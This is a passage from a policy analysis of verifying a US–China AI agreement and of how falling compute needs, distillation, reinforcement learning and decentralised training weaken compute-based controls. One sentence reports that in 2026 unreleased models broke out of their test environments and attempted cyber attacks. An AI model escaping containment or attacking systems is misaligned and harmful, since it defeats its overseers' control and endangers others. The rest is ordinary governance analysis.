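According to the article in War on the Rocks, technical progress alone is unlikely to make such agreements possible. It begins with the 1963 negotiations on a complete ban on nuclear tests, in which the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year on its territory and the United States wanted seven. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but every inspection was also an opportunity to spy. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that required intrusive inspections.

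AI raises the same difficulty because permitted and prohibited work take place on the same machines. To check a training run, an inspector may want to know how many chips a site has, how they are connected and how busy they are. This information also reveals how quickly a country could mobilise its computing power and which sites do military work. Even reports confirming only that each run complied could show how often a laboratory trains new models.

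According to War on the Rocks, a program that detects hidden training more reliably can also extract more secrets from the same data, including data that inspectors stored years earlier. If governments respond by collecting less data, they leave more doubt about compliance, which domestic opponents of the treaty can use to demand more inspections.

In their research on power signals, Gargiulo and Kulp note that other researchers have used physical signals from chips to reconstruct the design of neural networks and even their parameters. A probe that an inspector installs to detect training could therefore also be used for spying.

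But detection does not need all the detail such a probe collects. Gargiulo and Kulp cut their ten million readings a second by a factor of 256 with little loss of accuracy, and the simulated site meter needed only two readings a second. A sealed device could analyse the signal on the spot, report the result and delete the rest. The inspected country would want to examine the device to confirm this, and the inspecting country would want to be certain that nobody had altered it during the examination. According to War on the Rocks, it is conjecture whether monitoring can separate evidence of compliance from secrets when the opponent is a state.

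Commercial satellites already show the location and approximate size of many large data centres, so declaring these sites reveals little. Information about what they are computing is the most sensitive. Inspectors need much less of it to check whether a training run exceeded a threshold than to enforce rules on training methods, so a narrow agreement is easier to verify.

### Why China would sign

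Even perfect inspections would not give either government a reason to accept limits. War on the Rocks considers an exchange of warnings more plausible, because both sides could continue development and neither would have to fear being surprised. The exchange would appeal to them only if they expected any lead to be temporary, since a country that thought it was about to gain a decisive advantage would prefer not to warn its rival.

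The treaty that Scher and colleagues at MIRI propose relies on fear of a shared catastrophe. They argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify a halt, and they estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They accept that the United States would lose its lead under the treaty and that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

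In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for slower development of frontier AI, after incidents in which unreleased models broke out of their test environments and attempted cyber attacks. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026), published the following month on the legal website Lawfare, argued that China would not accept a deal that left it permanently in second place. It therefore recommended that the United States be prepared to threaten to throttle China's progress, and to give up the threat in exchange for an agreement that slows both countries.

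Export controls are the most obvious way to carry out such a threat. Restricting chipmaking tools and memory would put more pressure on Beijing than restricting finished chips, which the Chinese government already discourages companies from buying. The threat would probably weaken as China's own supply chain grew, so Washington could not wait too long to make a deal. If Washington offered more chips as a reward, inspectors would have more Chinese computing power to track.

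The kind of limit also affects whether China would agree. The United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China, and freezing each country's total would preserve that difference. A limit on the size of a single training run would treat the two more equally, because both have enough chips to reach any threshold now under discussion. Chinese developers, whose best models are a few months behind the American ones, could then catch up while American developers waited. This would make the agreement easier for China to accept and harder for the United States.

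## Training with less compute or without one large site

Every control described so far, from export licences to treaty inspections, is based on the assumption that dangerous capabilities require a very large amount of compute, concentrated at a few large sites. The compute needed for a given capability is falling several-fold a year. Training across many sites is also becoming practical, but more slowly, and only organisations that already control the largest sites could soon do it at frontier scale.

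### How fast the requirement falls

Developers keep finding better model designs, data and training settings, so later models match earlier ones with fewer operations. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, cite research finding that the compute needed to reach a fixed accuracy in image recognition halved every nine months from 2012 to 2022. They also report that GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, cost at least $4.6 million in cloud computing to train in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price. That is a fall of roughly two-thirds each year, partly due to cheaper hardware.

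For language models, a common estimate of the gain from better methods alone is also about threefold a year. Epoch AI has put it at about sixfold, with wide uncertainty. Estimates for developers catching up with an existing model are much higher, from 16-fold to 60-fold a year. These developers can copy published methods and train on the better model's answers, so they should improve faster than the leaders. Estimates also depend on whether they measure the fall in compute needed for a fixed capability or the rise in capability at a fixed amount of compute, a distinction made in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025).

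Yearly gains compound:

compute needed later = compute needed now / (yearly gain)^years

If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today will take 10^26 / 3^3 = 3.7 x 10^24 in three years. The last column of the table shows how long 750 H100s would then need at 40% utilisation. A foreign data centre may rent about that many to a Chinese company without a US licence. Today they would need almost 11 years to perform the 10^26 operations.

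| Yearly gain | Needed after one year | Needed after three years | Time on 750 H100s after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 3.3 x 10^25 | 3.7 x 10^24 | 143 days |
| 6x | 1.7 x 10^25 | 4.6 x 10^23 | 18 days |
| 16x | 6.3 x 10^24 | 2.4 x 10^22 | 23 hours |
| 60x | 1.7 x 10^24 | 4.6 x 10^20 | 26 minutes |

The 26-minute figure in the bottom row is a reason to doubt that anyone could keep up a 60-fold gain for three years. But even at the slowest rate, a job that would have taken 750 chips a decade would take them less than five months.

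The price of a training run falls faster than the compute it needs, because chips also get cheaper. Pilz and colleagues report that the computing power a dollar buys doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021. At the $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier, 10^26 operations cost $139 million. If training efficiency tripled every year, the cost would fall to $5.1 million after three years, and cheaper chips would reduce it further to about $1.8 million.

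A fixed threshold therefore becomes both too broad and too narrow over time. The compute used in frontier training runs has recently grown about fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), so more models exceed the threshold each year, while new models with the capabilities that first worried legislators fall below it. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a legislature would have to cut a threshold of 10^26 to 10^25 after 25 months to keep covering that capability. Ansari cites a warning that simply lowering thresholds to cover small dangerous systems would disrupt a lot of harmless academic and business work.

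### Distillation

Distillation saves even more compute. A better model, called the teacher, answers many questions, and the developer trains a smaller model, called the student, to give the same answers. A developer who has the teacher's weights can also train the student on the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, which contain more information than the answer alone.

Suppose a teacher with a trillion parameters writes 10 billion tokens of answers, and a student with 100 billion parameters trains on them:

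- writing the answers: 2 x 10^12 x 10^10 = 2 x 10^22
- training the student: 6 x 10^11 x 10^10 = 0.6 x 10^22

The total of 2.6 x 10^22 operations is 0.3% of the 9 x 10^24 used to pre-train a model of the student's size in the earlier example. It excludes the compute used to train the teacher, which somebody else may have paid for. Ansari notes that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute used in pre-training, and cites researchers who think fine-tuning is too widespread for regulators to track.

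Distillation probably helps developers catch up more than it helps them pull ahead, since the student model mostly learns what the teacher model can already do. A company that offers its model only as an online service can look for customers who collect answers in bulk, and can close their accounts. Hardware controls don't do this, and nobody can once a model's weights are public. Ansari concludes that controls tied only to training compute will need continuous adjustment, and that regulators must eventually supplement them with tests of what models can do.

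### Reinforcement learning and longer answers

Developers have also moved part of the work from pre-training to reinforcement learning, where the model's attempts at tasks are a form of inference. According to Epoch AI, producing these attempts takes more chip time than updating the model, because the chips spend much of that time reading from memory. In the start-up Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2 project, more than 800 machines contributed to training a model with 32 billion parameters. The machines that produced attempts used four times as much compute as those that updated the model.

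In reinforcement learning, the machines that generate training samples do not need fast links to one another. They can use a version of the model that is a few updates old, often two to five, while the newest parameters are being sent. Reinforcement learning therefore depends less than pre-training on a single tightly connected cluster. It also makes chips with high memory bandwidth, such as Nvidia's H20, more useful than you would expect from their total processing performance (TPP).

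Users can improve a finished model's results without any more training compute by letting it reason for longer or make several attempts. Suppose a model solves a hard problem on 2% of attempts, and a program can recognise a correct solution. With 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success rises to 1 - 0.98^100, or about 87%.

But for each new problem, those hundred attempts use a hundred times as much computing as one. A group with a few dozen chips could run a capable model this way for a handful of problems, but a company or an army that wanted the same quality for everyone would need a great many chips. The move towards inference therefore makes training thresholds less informative and the total number of chips more important.

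### Why the largest developers gain too

Better training methods also help the developers with the most chips. Pilz and colleagues describe two effects of the same improvement. The access effect makes a given level of performance cheaper for everyone, and the performance effect lets a given investment buy more performance.

Suppose a large developer can afford 5 x 10^26 operations and a small one 5 x 10^24, and better methods triple the value of each operation every year. The small developer can match the large one's present model after:

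ln(100) / ln(3) = 4.2 years.

By then, the large developer's 5 x 10^26 operations achieve what would have taken 5 x 10^28 with the old methods, so the developer is still a hundredfold ahead. Pilz and colleagues infer that dangerous capabilities will most likely appear first in the models of the largest investors. Overseeing those investors can then address the most severe risks, "at least for a time".

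*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) strengthens this argument. It finds that most past efficiency gains came from changes that help more as training runs grow, and only a minor share from improvements that help equally at every scale. If so, a developer with few chips would benefit less than the average rate of algorithmic progress suggests.

The argument has limits. Where performance has a ceiling, as in recognising handwritten digits, others catch up once the leader can no longer improve. If the leader publishes its weights, others can use the model without training it themselves. A lead also gives little protection if attack is much easier than defence. Pilz and colleagues suggest that the most advanced models could find software vulnerabilities before attackers with weaker models exploit them, but fear that biotechnology may favour the attacker.

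Controls on compute thus mainly delay developers, and the length of the delay depends on the catch-up rate. A developer whose compute stays at a tenth of what the leader used needs 25 months to match the leader's model if the compute required falls threefold a year, 15 months if it falls sixfold, ten if 16-fold and seven if 60-fold. If compute in the United States and China grows 2.5-fold a year and the sevenfold gap between them persists, the two fastest rates imply a Chinese lag of about five to six months, close to the lag researchers observe. The similarity may be a coincidence, since national totals do not show how much compute any one developer has.

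Pilz and colleagues recommend that governments require the largest developers to test for dangerous capabilities and share the results, so that others can prepare defences before those capabilities spread.

### Why training needs constant communication

Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* says that chips in an ordinary training run exchange updates several times a second. A data centre's network can handle this easily, but a home internet connection, which uploads at perhaps 60 megabits per second, is far too slow. Epoch AI calculates that at this speed a single update of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, would take about eight days. The model's training involved some 235,000 updates, so the exchanges alone would take about 5,000 years.

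Working in step also makes a run fragile, because every chip waits for the slowest. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) note in *Agora* that Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s. In a data centre, staff can replace a faulty chip and restart from the last saved copy. A run that depends on strangers' computers would constantly lose participants.

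In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind introduced a method called DiLoCo that needs much less communication. It repeats the following cycle:

1. Each site starts with the same copy of the model and its own share of the training data.
2. It trains for many steps without contacting the other sites.
3. It works out how far its parameters have moved since the start of the cycle.
4. The sites average these changes, apply the result to the shared model and begin again.

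The researchers let each site take up to 500 steps between exchanges, which cut the traffic up to 500-fold with only a small loss of quality. Others have reduced it further by rounding the numbers being sent to a few bits or by sending only the largest changes.

Copies of a model that train separately drift apart, which makes training less efficient. Epoch AI cites results in which going from one site to eight had the same effect as losing a third of the compute. If that pattern continued to 10,000 sites, training would take about six times as much compute as on a single cluster to reach the same result, but nobody has tested this.

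Google has since removed most of the waiting. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which each group of chips sends its changes to a central program when it can, and the program goes ahead without any group that is late. With eight groups and models of up to 9 billion parameters, the method matched the results of ordinary training while using about a hundredth of the bandwidth. The researchers physically used only thousands of chips, but they also simulated the failures expected among 1.2 million. In that simulation, the new method kept 88% of the chips' time productive, compared with 58% for ordinary training that can continue on the remaining chips when some fail.

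Google DeepMind (2026) reports training a model with 12 billion parameters across four regions of the United States, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. The trillion-parameter example is more than 80 times as large. Sending its two terabytes of parameters once over a 5-gigabit link would take about 53 minutes, so a frontier run over such links would rely heavily on exchanging data rarely and compressing it. Nobody has publicly demonstrated training this way at that size.

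### One company with several campuses

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes large cloud companies that train across their own sites from communities that train over the internet. A large company can lay its own fibre and exchange corrections at every step, as it would inside one building. Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 across neighbouring buildings, and Nvidia has tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 km apart, according to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*.

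Epoch AI worked out what a much larger version would require, using a hypothetical project that links 23 sites in the eastern United States, each near a gas power plant with 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity. Together the sites would draw 10 gigawatts (GW) and could perform 5 x 10^28 operations in about 100 days, a hundred times as many as Grok 4's training took.

A signal takes about 24 milliseconds to travel around the 4,800 km of fibre, and sending the corrections for a model with 72 trillion parameters takes another fifth of a second. Each training step involves nearly five seconds of computing, so the exchange would lengthen the run by 5% at most. The network would cost about $410 million, which is small compared with some $90 billion for building the data centres and another $150 billion for the servers.

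Epoch AI nevertheless expects companies to prefer single campuses while they can get enough power, because linked sites require more engineering work, add points of failure and need permits in several states. Linked sites become attractive at around 10 GW, which Epoch AI projects for the largest training clusters by the end of the decade. They also help companies that are waiting for power, because connection requests above 200 MW can take more than 55 months and utilities can replace a medium-sized customer more easily than a very large one.

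Linked campuses do little to hide a training run. Each site in Epoch AI's design would still be among the larger data centres in the country, and one company would own or rent them all. Local authorities would have less bargaining power, though. If a county refuses one of 23 sites, the developer loses about 4% of its capacity and can look for a replacement in another state. Laws that limit the size of each site also fail to cover the combined capacity, although the November 2026 export rule counts linked data centres together. To measure the size of a training run, an inspector has to add up the computation done at every site that took part.

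### Training over the internet

People who train models by pooling their machines over the ordinary internet work on a much smaller scale. The table lists the best-known runs, with compute calculated as six operations per parameter for each token.

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Compute | How many times larger the 145-day example run is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6.0 x 10^22 | 8,300 |
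| Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 x 10^23 | 1,700 |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 x 10^23 | 1,050 |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 x 10^22 | 19,000 |

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest such training run. Anyone could join, but each participant was expected to have at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, which means an expensive server rather than a home computer. At most 20 participants contributed to any one update. With eight chips each, 20 participants would have the processing power of about 365 H100s. The 100,000-chip cluster in the example run could do the same training in a little over three hours.

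The method itself worked well. Participants trained for 20 minutes at a time and then spent about 70 seconds exchanging highly compressed changes, so the chips were busy about 94% of the time. On standard tests the model did about as well as Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023 after training it in the usual way on nearly twice as much text. Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, considers the decentralised model comparable to a decent model from 2023 or 2024. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey from June, describes it as the largest model trained on decentralised infrastructure to its authors' knowledge.

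Pluralis-8B is closer to training by volunteers with small machines. Avraham and colleagues split the model into seven stages, so that a consumer graphics card needed to hold only one, and compressed the data passed between stages about a hundredfold. Over 40 days, 330 machines took part, and the system handled machines joining 669 times and leaving 607 times. It was 63% as efficient as a centralised H100 cluster, but it did no more work than about 20 H100s would have done in that time at 40% utilisation.

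Training over the internet is growing quickly from this small base. Epoch AI finds that the largest such runs have grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, four times as fast as frontier training. If both trends continued, internet runs would catch up with frontier runs by about mid-2031. At 20-fold a year, an internet run would pass 10^25 operations in spring 2027 and 10^26 around the end of that year.

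Epoch AI doubts that enough people will contribute their chips to training over the internet. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could have performed about 2 x 10^25 operations in 100 days at its peak. The computers of the Bitcoin network, whose owners earn money from them, are worth about $30 billion. The same sum spent on AI chips would support a training run of 3 x 10^27 operations. Epoch AI therefore estimates that such training could grow between 30-fold and 3,000-fold, but does not expect it to reach the frontier this decade.

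Better training methods let the same pool of machines train a more capable model. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, matching Grok 4 will take about 1.9 x 10^25 operations in July 2028, three years after its release. A project the size of Folding@home could then do it in about three months, plus the time for any extra compute needed to make up for training over the internet. If frontier training runs grow fivefold a year, they will by then use 125 times as much compute as Grok 4's did.

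Ansari cites the concern that training among equal participants cannot be shut down, because no single participant controls it. Current projects do have points of control. Pluralis runs a central service that admits each machine to the training run. Covenant-72B's participants exchange their changes to the model through storage rented from the American company Cloudflare, and a validator chooses which changes to accept. Identifiable companies organise both projects, so a regulator would know whom to ask. A future project could do without such services, and it would then be unclear who had to notify a regulator or publish a safety plan.

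### Which controls weaken first

The developments differ greatly in what they affect and how soon:

| Development | Controls it weakens most | When |
|---|---|---|
| Better methods | Fixed compute thresholds and limits on small rentals | A tenfold loss every 7 to 25 months |
| Distillation | Chip and cloud restrictions meant to preserve a lead | Now |
| Reinforcement learning and longer answers | Training thresholds and chip limits that ignore memory | Now |
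| Linked campuses | Building permits and size limits for single sites | Around 2030, or sooner where power is short |
| Training over the internet | Customer checks, searches for large sites and inspections | From about 2027 for runs above 10^25, after 2030 for the frontier |

Better training methods most undermine a compute threshold meant to cover a particular dangerous capability, because that threshold would have to keep falling. A threshold meant to identify the leading developers has to keep rising, so a legislature with both aims needs two thresholds.

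Restrictions on the total number of advanced chips a country can obtain lose less of their effect as training methods improve. More efficient methods let everyone do more with each chip, but a country with a tenth as many chips as another still has a tenth of the other's capacity to experiment, train models and serve users.

The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose sets limits low enough to cover today's training runs over the internet. Both Covenant-72B and Pluralis-8B would have needed approval under its threshold of 10^22 operations. A Covenant participant's eight B200s are equivalent to about 18 H100s, just above the 16 that the treaty would let people keep outside monitored sites. A single consumer graphics card is far below that limit, and US export controls also exempt most such cards. Governments could extend the rules to these cards, but they would then be regulating hardware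 that millions of people use to play video games.
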